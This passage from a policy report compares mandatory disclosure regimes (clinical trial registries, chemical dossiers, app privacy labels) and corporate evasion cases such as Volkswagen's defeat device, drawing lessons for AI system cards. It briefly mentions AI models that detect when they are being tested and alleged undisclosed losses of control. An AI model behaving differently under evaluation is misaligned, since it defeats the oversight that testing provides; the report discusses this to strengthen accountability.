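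This trial could not show what happens when the incentive to cheat is strong, because a hobbyist loses little by waiting a week to release a model. A laboratory study could create that incentive by giving teams of practitioners a model with a hidden flaw, a budget for testing, and a bonus for releasing it early. Some teams would have to publish every test result, while others could choose which to publish. Because the researchers would have planted the flaw themselves, they could tell from the test logs which teams had missed it and which had found it but not disclosed it. They could also see whether compulsory disclosure made teams test less, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts.

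The AI Office could randomise its own checks of frontier developers. Before each round of Model Reports, it could announce that it would repeat some cybersecurity tests but no biology tests at one company, and the reverse at another. It could then compare the two subjects within each company, much as Gujarat's audit firms were compared under both systems. The results would be rough because there are so few companies, and developers might become more careful about every test. The trial would also measure only the effect of checking, since every company in it would already have to file a report.

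## Clinical trials, chemicals and app labels: what happened when documents became compulsory

Nobody has run such a trial on AI developers, but medicine, chemicals and the app stores offer a rougher comparison. In all three, documents that researchers or officials had once only encouraged became compulsory, and outsiders later compared many of them with other sources, such as a published article or an app's actual data traffic. Some rules stop an author from going ahead until the document exists, while others set a deadline that falls after the author already has what it wanted.

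### Medical journals make registration a condition of publication

A clinical trial's entry in a public registry records the researchers' plans, including how many patients they will recruit and the primary outcome, which is the result they will judge the treatment by. Suppose researchers test a useless drug on ten unrelated measures, such as pain, sleep and blood pressure. If each has a 5% chance of producing a falsely significant result, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers who choose their primary outcome after seeing the results can present that fluke as the finding. Readers can catch this if the registry entry predates the trial.

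A 1997 US law required sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for a trial, to list trials for serious diseases, but industry had a "fairly poor record" of doing so, according to *Clinical Trial Listings and Results Go Public* in Applied Clinical Trials. In September 2004, a group of leading medical journals announced that they would consider a trial starting after 1 July 2005 for publication only if its researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient, according to *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005). Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register.

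Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries in the main US registry before and after that deadline. The total rose 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, in less than five months. The registry had taken five years to collect the first 13,153. Ganguli reports in *A Question of Quality* that universities had the sharpest increase before the deadline. This makes sense because academics' careers depend on publication, which the editors controlled even though they could not fine anyone.

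Some of the jump came from a backlog of old trials. In Japan's registry, new entries also peaked around September 2005 but then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*. From April 2007, researchers also had to register before applying for certain Japanese government grants, and monthly entries did not start to rise until mid-2008. The journals' condition affected only researchers who hoped to publish in them or in other journals with the same policy.

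### What the registry entries contained

The editors knew that researchers could satisfy the rule without providing useful information. They required 20 items of information and complained that some drug companies had entered "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. They said they would read the entries and treat such phrases as inadequate. Zarin and colleagues found that the share of company trials with a vague drug name fell from 10% to 2% between May and October 2005. All of the vague names had come from four companies. But companies left the primary outcome field blank for 24% of the trials they newly registered in that period.

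Registration gradually became normal. A 2009 study cited in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* found that 28% of trials in ten top medical journals were unregistered. Ten years later, *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* checked 559 published trials and found only four unregistered. The samples are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

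Many researchers registered too late for the entry to work as a plan. In the 2019 sample, 16.5% had registered after the study was complete. *Surgical trials and trial registers* examined 103 trials in journals that told authors to register. Researchers had registered 85 of them, but only 15 clearly before recruitment began. Some of those journals evidently published trials that broke their own rule, perhaps because editors did not want to reject a good manuscript over its registration date.

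Registry entries also often fail to match the published articles. A review of 27 earlier studies, *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, found that the primary outcome differed in a median of 31% of trials. *Outcome Discrepancies and Selective Reporting* found a lower rate, 18%, in the five leading journals it examined. The rate was 33.4% among the 389 trials in the 2019 sample that had registered a clear primary outcome in advance. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* still found a major discrepancy in 26.7% of trials in gastroenterology and liver journals in 2024.

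A mismatch isn't always misconduct, because researchers sometimes change a measure for a good reason. The most common discrepancy in the 2024 study was in when they took the measurement. Vague entries are worse in one way, because nobody can detect a departure from them. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 13% of trials had registered an outcome too vaguely to allow a comparison.

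Still, the registry made all these checks possible. Before 2005, a reader usually had no way to discover that a researcher had swapped one outcome for another. The journals mostly did not compare a manuscript with its registry entry before publishing it, which would take an editor perhaps half an hour.

### Results that fall due after the trial

Posting a trial's results is a separate duty, and sponsors have complied with it much less consistently. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of certain trials to post results in the registry within a year of last measuring the primary outcome. A rule that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials the law covers. By the deadline, the sponsor has finished the trial and may have lost interest in the treatment.

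DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole registry and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2017 rule. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of these trials. DeVito and Goldacre repeated the analysis with January 2021 data in *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*. The FDA published its own estimate in 2026. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, gives the figure from an independent tracker.

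| Date and source | Trials due | Results posted on time | Results posted at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019, DeVito and colleagues | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| January 2021, DeVito and Goldacre | 8,863 | 39.5% | 68.8% |
| 2026, FDA | Not stated | Not stated | 70.4% |
| 2026, independent tracker | Not stated | Not stated | 78.5% |

More results reach the registry eventually, but these figures show no sign that sponsors have started reporting on time. Europe has a similar record. *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that sponsors there posted 48% of results within the legal time limit and that the European Medicines Agency is introducing new enforcement measures.

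The 2021 study compares compliance with several duties under one law. Sponsors had registered 88.4% of trials on time, and for 75.6% they had confirmed within the past year that the entry was accurate. Among trials whose full results had gone through the registry's quality control, 99.1% had the required protocol and analysis plan, or a declaration that no such plan existed, compared with 3.1% of trials without submitted results.

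The 99.1% overstates compliance because it covers only sponsors who were already complying with the main duty. The 88.4% is also too high, because the registry omits trials that were never registered. But the size of the differences fits a simple explanation. Sponsors supply the protocol because it is a required part of a submission they are already making. They register on time because journals want it and it takes little effort. Posting the results takes much more work, may embarrass them, and isn't required for anything they want.

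Some sponsors appear to have avoided the results deadline by leaving finished trials marked "ongoing" indefinitely, according to earlier research cited in *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*. The law makes sponsors responsible for keeping their entries accurate, but someone has to notice when, for example, a trial due to end in 2019 is still listed as ongoing.

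### Fines that nobody has imposed

The results law allows harsher penalties than SB 53. At the 2019 rate, the FDA could fine a sponsor up to $12,103 a day, or $4.4 million for one trial that was a year late. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion by September 2019, but the FDA had collected no fines by then.

The FDA has still collected no penalties, as far as the public record shows. Between 2013 and April 2026, it sent 232 preliminary warnings, called pre-notices, and from 2021 it sent eight formal notices of noncompliance, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). The penalties column in the agency's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement table was empty in July 2026. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026) reports that two more companies received notices in October. Campaigners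 had petitioned the FDA to start fining sponsors, and the agency refused but agreed to make its pre-notices public, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

One difficulty is determining who must report what. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, the law does not cover most of the more than 500,000 studies in the registry. TranspariMED says that FDA staff must examine each trial's files to decide whether the law covers it. New York City had the same difficulty with its hiring law. In March 2026, the FDA tried a less laborious approach and emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. Critics told the New York Times that the agency should simply impose fines.

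The critics may be right, but writing to individual sponsors seems to be effective. By August 2021, sponsors had supplied the missing information in more than 90% of the cases covered by the FDA's first 58 pre-notices, although a theoretical $4 million fine had not previously prompted them to do so.

Even this poorly enforced duty probably achieved more than guidance. The World Health Organization recommends posting results within about a year, whether or not any law requires it. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found in October 2020 that about 90% of the universities' due trials had no results in the US registry. The US law covered only four of the due trials. Among all trials that were due under the law, about 31% lacked results in January 2021. The comparison is rough, because British universities may have published in journals or other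 registries and drug companies have more staff for such work. But I don't expect those differences to explain the whole gap.

Companies comply much better when they need something else from the regulator. A company with an application before the FDA, for example, has to certify that it has met the registry rules. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind the approval of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Companies posted results for 10 of 101 trials before the 2007 law applied and for all 41 afterwards. Among trials with disappointing results, 17 of 29 were unpublished or published misleadingly before the law applied, compared with one of six afterwards. These numbers are small and the industry was also under pressure from several scandals, so the improvement was not all due to the law.

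Duties after approval have a mixed record too. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that many of the studies the FDA orders companies to carry out after it approves a product are late. But RAPS's *Study* of July 2026 reported that companies had completed such requirements and commitments for nearly nine in ten drugs that had them at approval. These findings can both be true, because a company that needs the FDA's goodwill for its next drug has a reason to finish the study but much less reason to finish it quickly.

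Posted results are not always accurate either. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared registry entries for large, late-stage trials with the matching articles in leading journals. At least one item differed in 74% of cases. The mistake may be in the article, and many of the discrepancies could be trivial. But the registry's staff, who check whether a submission is complete and makes sense, cannot compare it with the patients' records.

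### Chemicals in the United States

Chemical regulators, by contrast, faced thousands of substances that had been on sale for decades with hardly any public safety data. In 1998, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) searched for six basic kinds of hazard information on about 2,800 chemicals that were each made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. It found all six for 7% of the chemicals and none for 43%.

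The EPA responded with a voluntary programme, the High Production Volume Challenge. A company that sponsored a chemical listed the existing data, proposed tests to fill the gaps and let the public comment on the plan. Companies sponsored more than 2,200 chemicals, knowing that the EPA might order tests on those nobody sponsored. That was a strong result for a voluntary programme, and better than AI developers have achieved with their own commitments.

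The programme was less successful at getting complete data. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that a few hundred chemicals had no sponsor. Environmental Defense, an advocacy group that had helped to set up the programme, complained in *High Hopes, Low Marks* (2007) that many final data sets were missing after the deadline. The EPA's threat to require tests was also weaker than it looked, because the agency first had to show that a chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, which is hard to do without data. In 2006 it ordered tests on 17 of the chemicals.

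In the US, a company must send the EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts producing a new chemical. The notice describes the molecule, its uses and how workers might be exposed to it. The company must attach any test data it has, but it does not have to run any tests. The Government Accountability Office reported that only about 15% of notices contained health or safety test data, so EPA scientists often estimated a chemical's dangers from similar molecules.

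Since 2016, the EPA has had to decide on each new chemical before production starts, which makes the system close to an approval regime. Companies file notices because they cannot lawfully start production otherwise. But Congress still did not require a minimum set of tests, so a complete notice may contain very little evidence. Companies must also hand over any test results they have, which discourages testing, as Polinsky and Shavell described.

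### Europe's "no data, no market"

The EU's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, is the clearest example of a release condition in any of these industries. Under an article titled "No data, no market", a company may not make or import a tonne or more of a substance a year unless it has registered it. The required information increases with the quantity. The deadlines for registering older substances were in 2010, 2013 and 2018, and by the last of these, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances. No voluntary programme has covered nearly as many, although REACH also applies to far smaller quantities than the US Challenge did.

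The European Chemicals Agency checks that a dossier is complete before it issues a registration number. Under the regulation, this check must not assess the quality or adequacy of the data. For years, software did nearly all of the checking. It could confirm that a company had entered text under "reason for not testing", but not whether the text actually gave a reason. In 2016, the agency began having staff read some of these entries.

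For *REACH Compliance* (2015), Germany's environment agency and Federal Institute for Risk Assessment screened registration dossiers for substances that companies produced at more than 1,000 tonnes a year, the group with the strictest requirements. They checked whether each dossier had the required information on matters such as damage to genes, harm to unborn children and breakdown in the environment. More than half of the dossiers failed on at least one.

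The reviewers could not reach a verdict on many other entries because companies had submitted arguments instead of test results. REACH lets a company infer one substance's effects from those of a similar substance, partly to spare animals. A sound inference saves money and prevents suffering, but it is hard to distinguish from a poor one until a toxicologist reads the argument.

In its own checks in 2018, the European Chemicals Agency also found important information missing from about three quarters of the dossiers it examined in detail. It had picked many of them because it suspected gaps, so the rate for all dossiers was probably lower. The regulation originally required it to examine only 5% of dossiers in each tonnage band, and the EU raised that to 20% in 2020. When the agency finds a gap, it asks for the missing data and gives the company time to produce it, often years if that requires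 an animal study. The substance normally stays on sale in the meantime.

Under REACH's "no data, no market" rule, companies sold many substances with incomplete data. I don't think this makes REACH a failure, because the missing items are visible, a named company is responsible for each dossier, and the agency can demand the rest. Under the US system for new chemicals, regulators often had no data to check.

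### Privacy labels in the app stores

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed in 2009 that privacy information should look like a food label. Apple made a version of this compulsory on 8 December 2020. Developers submitting a new app or an update to its App Store must fill in a questionnaire about the data the app collects, and Apple turns the answers into a short label. The label shows, for example, whether the developer uses the data to track people across other companies' apps. Apple can refuse an app without a label, so the label is a release condition set by a company rather than a government.

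Developers fill in the privacy labels themselves. Apple says it audits labels and works with developers to correct them, but it does not check each one before an app goes on sale. In January 2021, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested about two dozen apps and found false labels on more than a dozen. One, a game about slime, was labeled as collecting no data but sent identifying information to Facebook, Google and others.

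The largest study of label accuracy is *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built a system that runs an iPhone app automatically, records what the app sends over the internet and identifies which part of its code sent it. The system then infers the purpose, such as advertising, and compares its findings with the label. In well over half of the 5,102 apps tested, the label did not match the app's behaviour. The most common fault was leaving out data that the app collected.

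Not all of these developers were lying. Many build their apps with ready-made components from advertising or analytics companies and do not know what data the components send. Others misunderstood Apple's definitions. Such developers can fill in every field honestly and still publish a false label, because the process does not require them to check their app's network traffic. Similarly, *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) found that about four in five apps whose labels said they collected no data contained at least one known tracking component.

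A rule that applies only at submission also doesn't cover existing apps. Balash and colleagues took regular snapshots of more than 1.6 million apps for *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022). Nearly two years after the rule began, 70.1% had a label, and most of the growth came from new apps. Developers of about 42% of the labelled apps claimed to collect no data. The researchers suspected that many chose this answer because it was the quickest way through the form. Hardly any developers changed a label after writing it.

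Google introduced its equivalent, the Data Safety section, in 2022. *See No Evil* (2023), by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared these sections for 40 of the most popular Android apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%. Google objected, fairly, that a privacy policy may cover all of a company's products while the label describes one app. Mozilla's result is therefore much weaker evidence than Lalaine's, since two documents can differ without either misdescribing the app. Mozilla's criticism of Google's definitions was stronger. A developer does not have to report "sharing" when it passes data to a service provider, so a label can follow the rules and still mislead an ordinary reader.

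### Scores on the five properties

| Document | On time | Complete | Accurate | Kept up to date | Matched by conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | Mostly, though often late in surgery | Mostly, with some vague outcomes | Few systematic checks | About three quarters | Roughly a fifth to a third of trials depart from the plan |
| Trial results | About 40% | Good once staff have reviewed them | Often differ from the article in some detail | Little evidence | Does not apply, since the trial is over |
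| US premanufacture notices | Yes | Yes, but the law asks for little | Little evidence | Does not apply before production | Little evidence |
| REACH dossiers | Yes, for nearly all substances on sale | Poor for large-volume substances | Hard to judge where arguments replace tests | Weak enough that the EU set update deadlines in 2020 | Little evidence |
| App privacy labels | Yes for new apps and updates | Often omit data | Poor | Poor | Poor |

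Requiring a document before granting something its author wants gets the document written, but its accuracy depends on somebody checking it. The first claim holds up well. Journals, the EU and Apple each got large numbers of documents quickly this way, while the duty to post trial results did much worse despite its heavy fines. The main qualification is that the gatekeeper has to be willing to refuse. The surgical journals were not always willing, and an app store that earns a commission on sales may not be either.

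Two cases don't fit this pattern neatly. The US Challenge produced data for most of its chemicals without a gate, and drug companies posted results for all 41 approval trials under a duty that had a poor record elsewhere. In both cases, the companies expected to deal with the same regulator again and had reason to fear what it might do next. Such a relationship may substitute for a gate, at least in an industry with a few large firms.

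Whether checking catches errors depends on what the checker compares the document with. Apple's questionnaire and the REACH software check only that the form is complete. The registry's staff can also spot a nonsensical result, but they see only what the sponsor sends. Outsiders found the errors by examining something the document's author did not control, such as an app's traffic, much as repeat measurements exposed false pollution audits in Gujarat. None of these three industries ran an experiment on checking, so the evidence that it would have prevented the errors is indirect. The fall in vague drug names after the editors promised to read the entries is about the strongest evidence available.

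### Where AI is different

An AI system card resembles an app label more than a drug file because it is usually self-attested, but it is harder to check. Lalaine could test 5,102 apps because intercepting an app's traffic shows whether it sends data. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon can't be observed that way. An outsider has to try to elicit it, and a failure may only mean that the outsider didn't try hard enough.

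Chemists also have standard test methods developed over decades. Laboratories in two countries can follow the same written procedure for testing whether a substance damages genes, and regulators in both will accept the result. That is why the German reviewers could call a dossier incomplete without much argument. AI developers have few tests that everyone accepts, and those soon become too easy for new models. Developers can also change a model every few weeks, whereas a chemical stays the same molecule after registration.

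Documentation rules would in some ways be easier to enforce for AI than for clinical trials. The FDA has to keep track of thousands of sponsors, while an official could write to every frontier developer in a morning. If the FDA's pre-notices are any guide, a letter might be enough to get a developer to produce a missing document.

Trial registration may be the easiest of these ideas to borrow, because it does not require people to agree on the right test. A developer could tell an authority in advance which tests it will run, how it will score them and which result would make it add safeguards. Safety frameworks include some of this, but rarely the scoring method. If Larkfield, the invented company, had filed its plan to count refusals as wrong answers, a specialist could have objected before the company had a reassuring result to defend. The plan would need a date that the company could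 not alter, and someone would have to compare it with the finished card.

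## Cases in which firms evaded a pre-release duty

Many of the faults in trial registries, chemical dossiers and app labels came from confusion or neglect. Volkswagen, Boeing, Cruise and TikTok had more at stake, and official findings detail how each evaded a duty to inform a regulator. Volkswagen and Boeing misled the authorities even though they needed regulatory approval, which is the strictest kind of rule.

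### Volkswagen's emissions certificates

Before selling a new car in the US, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the EPA. Its application must include standard emissions test results and describe every device that changes how the pollution controls work. The EPA does not certify cars with a "defeat device", which weakens those controls in normal driving without an accepted reason. California's Air Resources Board issues its own certificates for cars sold in the state.

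Around 2006, Volkswagen managers realised that they could not design a diesel engine that both met new US limits on nitrogen oxides and attracted enough buyers there, according to facts the company admitted in its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice. Cheating on the emissions limits allowed the group to sell about 585,000 diesel cars in the US between 2009 and 2015. In the larger models, it also let engineers fit a smaller tank for exhaust-cleaning fluid, which left more room in the trunk.

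The official tests follow a published sequence of speeds, so engineers wrote software that recognised the sequence. The car kept its emissions within the limit during a test, but on the road it cut back the pollution controls and emitted up to about 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the limit allowed. Some engineers objected in the autumn of 2006, but a head of engine development decided to proceed and told them, in substance, not to get caught.

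In 2012 some Volkswagen cars developed faults, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads. Volkswagen responded by updating the software to detect tests more reliably by also checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, which nobody does in a laboratory test. The company told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve the cars.

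Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from three cars on the road and reported in 2014 that two of them, both from Volkswagen, far exceeded the limit. Californian and federal officials then ran their own tests and questioned the company for about 18 months, while its staff gave false technical explanations. The officials threatened not to certify the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee defied instructions and told them that some cars treated their exhaust differently during tests.

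Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The total of $20 billion is roughly $34,000 per car. The company also had to start testing its cars on the road, with the same type of equipment that had been used to detect its evasion.

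### Boeing's 737 MAX

Before US airlines could fly the Boeing 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether the plane was airworthy and how much extra training the pilots of the older 737 would need. Separate groups made the two decisions. The training group relied on a team of Boeing pilots to tell it about every relevant difference between the planes, and the group's report determined what the pilots' manuals had to cover.

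Boeing wanted the group to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours. "Level D" generally meant time in a multimillion-dollar full-flight simulator. The cheaper training would help Boeing compete with a new plane from Airbus. One employee wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, people would blame him for costing the company "tens of millions of dollars", according to facts Boeing admitted in an agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2021).

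The important difference was MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. In 2015, Boeing told the training group that MCAS worked only in an extreme high-speed turn, which a normal passenger flight would not include. Boeing later extended MCAS to nearly the plane's whole speed range, including speeds typical of take-off and landing. It disclosed this change to the FAA staff who judged airworthiness but not to the training group.

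In November 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX noticed the change to MCAS, a flight-control system, while using a simulator. He wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither corrected the mistake. The chief pilot then twice asked the training group to leave MCAS out of its report, saying it operated outside normal flight. The group agreed, and the manuals did not mention the system.

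Boeing had also planned much earlier to reduce scrutiny by presenting MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification requirements and more pilot training. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2013 email about the plan. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to check designs on its behalf agreed with the plan.

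The training group learned how widely MCAS could operate only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed the following March, killing 157 people. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS in both accidents. Regulators grounded the plane worldwide for 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area.

Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty and the rest was compensation for airlines and the victims' families (PubKGroup). The U.S. Department of Justice later found that Boeing had broken this agreement by failing to set up a proper compliance programme. Under a second deal, Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion, and prosecutors dropped the charge. The trial judge complained that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but said he had no authority to reject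 it (Insurance Journal, 2026). An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

It is less certain that the pilots meant to deceive anyone. Boeing admitted that they did, but a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot in 2022. One juror thought the affair was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to Flying. The training report was wrong whatever the pilots intended. The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, found that Boeing and the agency had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had still significantly misunderstood MCAS.

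### Cruise's crash report

The driverless-car company Cruise misled a regulator after an accident. It filed its report on time but left out the most damaging fact. The report was not a document required for release, but the case is still relevant because Cruise was reporting on its own product to officials who could act against it, as AI developers must when they report incidents under SB 53.

Cruise had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Its first report was due within a day and had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise vehicle did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

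California had recently allowed Cruise to carry paying passengers when the 2023 crash happened, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024). Cruise had reason to fear losing that permission. It could blame another driver for the first collision with a woman, but its own software was driving the car that then dragged her.

Cruise left the dragging out of its written report, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes. On a video call that morning, its staff had also left it out when they summarized the crash. They tried to show a video of the crash, but the part with the dragging did not play. Later that day, within hours of the report, Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video, which contradicted the report. The company did not correct the report, even in a follow-up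 ten days after the accident.

Cruise admitted to filing a false record to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million. General Motors, Cruise's owner, reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with the woman injured in the crash, according to The Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe*. California revoked the company's permit, and Cruise temporarily stopped all its operations. Losing the permit and stopping operations probably hurt Cruise more than the $2 million in fines, but the crash was part of the reason for both.

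### TikTok Lite

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a very large online platform must assess the risks of any new feature likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks, such as harm to users' health, and send the European Commission a report before launch. Of the four duties, this one most resembles those that now apply to frontier AI developers in Europe.

TikTok launched TikTok Lite in Spain and France in April 2024. Users earned points for watching videos, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for vouchers worth up to about one euro a day, according to ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns*. TikTok presumably hoped to gain users and keep them watching longer.

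TikTok launched its rewards programme without sending the Commission the assessment report, and the Commission discovered this when it asked for the report. On 17 April, it gave TikTok 24 hours to provide the report, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*. TikTok did not comply. The European Commission (2024) opened formal proceedings on 22 April and warned that it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself on 24 April.

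In August, TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another to get around the withdrawal. The Commission made these promises binding and closed the case. Breaking them could bring a fine of up to 6% of TikTok's global revenue, according to Eunews, but the main consequence of launching without the report was having to withdraw the programme.

### Seven ways round a rule

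The four companies' methods and the behaviour of AI developers suggest seven ways to evade a documentation rule. The table ranks them from easiest to hardest to detect. The AI examples illustrate each method, but no authority has found any of them to be illegal, and several happened before any relevant law existed.

| Method | AI example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Filing late or not at all | xAI published Grok 4's card six weeks after launch | Comparing two dates |
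| Leaving the jurisdiction | The owner of two Stable Diffusion models withdrew support for them partly because of the AI Act | Customers notice that the product has gone |
| Relabelling a release as a preview | Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" | Checking who can use the product |
| Filing generalities | Google said its training data "may include" copyrighted works | A reader who knows what a useful answer looks like |
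| Rewriting one's own standard | Google DeepMind replaced a numerical threshold with "historical rates" | Comparing the old text with the new one |
| Staying outside the definition | OpenAI called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model" | Company records, such as the computing power used in training |
| Withholding or falsifying | California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 of more than 80 losses of control | An insider, a subpoena or an independent measurement |

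Vague documents are easy to detect but hard to punish, because a prosecutor has to show that the law required something more specific. Leaving the jurisdiction may not be evasion, because a company that stops selling a product there obeys the law. Officials may prefer withdrawal to a badly documented product. Leaving becomes evasion if the company keeps serving the same customers from abroad or brings the product back under another name, which TikTok had to promise not to do.

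Staying outside the definition is among the hardest forms of evasion to challenge because outsiders often lack the facts. GPT-4.1 was an easy case because OpenAI announced its reasoning. It is harder to challenge a developer that decides the law doesn't apply and tells nobody, as the New York employers that posted no audit did.

Volkswagen's fraud was harder to detect than Boeing's omission because the official test confirmed what the company had written. Repeat measurements exposed the false pollution audits in Gujarat, but they would not have exposed Volkswagen's fraud, because the company's diesels would have passed the standard laboratory test again. AI models that detect when they are being tested create a similar problem, even when the developer is honest.

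A company may also change how it evades a rule when the rule changes, for example by filing a vague document instead of a late one. The 2026 disputes over OpenAI's framework loosely fit this pattern. A regulator that counts only missing documents could therefore report excellent compliance while the more serious evasion continued.

### When evasion is likely

As in the economic models, evasion is more likely when honest compliance, including any delay, costs more than the expected penalty. A company is also less likely to be caught if it decides for itself whether the rule applies, if only it holds the evidence, or if the person checking depends on it. The four cases provide stronger evidence for some of these conditions than for others.

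| Case | Honesty cost more than the expected penalty | The firm decided whether the rule applied | Only the firm held the evidence | The checker depended on the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Probably, while detection looked unlikely | No | It held the software, but anyone could measure the exhaust | No |
| Boeing | Probably, as its staff saw it | Partly, since its pilots chose what was relevant | No, because another FAA group knew | Yes, in part |
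| Cruise | Unclear | No | No, because NHTSA had the video | No |
| TikTok Lite | Possibly | Partly, since it had to judge the feature's impact | No, because the Commission could see that it had no report | No |

Suppose Volkswagen expected to earn $2,000 from each diesel car, an invented figure. With a loss of $34,000 per car if the company was caught, cheating would have been profitable only if the chance of detection was below about 6%. Managers in 2006 could not have known the eventual loss, but they must have either thought detection unlikely or not thought about it carefully.

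Volkswagen's incentives changed once the cars were on the road, because it would then face a penalty even if it confessed. If, for example, confessing would have cost $15 billion and getting caught later $20 billion, concealment would have been cheaper on average unless the chance of getting caught was above 75%. In April 2014, staff briefed a senior manager on the large fines the company might face, and Volkswagen continued to hide the software for more than a year.

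A company that must keep a document up to date, such as an AI developer with a system card, has little reason to correct an error it discovers if the penalty for confessing is nearly as large as the penalty for getting caught. After Volkswagen was exposed, prosecutors took about 20% off the bottom of the recommended range of fines because it had cooperated. Companies would have more reason to correct a document before anyone asks if doing so earned them a much larger discount.

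Weighing costs against penalties in this way also treats a company as a single person. The Boeing employee who worried about losing Level B expected to be blamed for it, while the company paid the penalty for the deception years later. A large corporate fine may do little to deter someone whose immediate concern is disappointing his boss.

**Deciding whether the rule applies.** This condition predicts missing documents better than false ones. TikTok's duty depended on a judgment about a feature's likely impact, and TikTok filed nothing. Volkswagen needed a certificate for every car and Cruise had to report its crash, so both filed, but with false information. A clearer definition of when the duty applied would have made little difference for either company.

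**Holding the evidence.** The condition that only the company holds the evidence fits these cases poorly. The university researchers could measure Volkswagen's exhaust without its help, some FAA staff knew about the change to MCAS, and NHTSA had Cruise's video. Evidence existed outside the company in every case, but the officials who relied on the company's document either did not have that evidence or had not compared it with the document. It is more accurate to say that evasion is likely when nobody checks the document against outside evidence.

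California could refuse to approve two Volkswagen engines and already suspected the company, but it relied on test results for the smaller engine and on the company's word for the larger one. For the smaller engine, officials had road measurements and their own tests, so they could keep rejecting Volkswagen's explanations. In January 2015, they also refused to approve the larger engine until Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, confirmed that it did not have the same problem. Audi gave them a false presentation on 24 March, and California approved the cars the next day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

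An AI developer's safety claims may be harder for outsiders to check than Volkswagen's emissions claims were. Exhaust is far easier to measure than a model's dangerous abilities, and outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer lets them.

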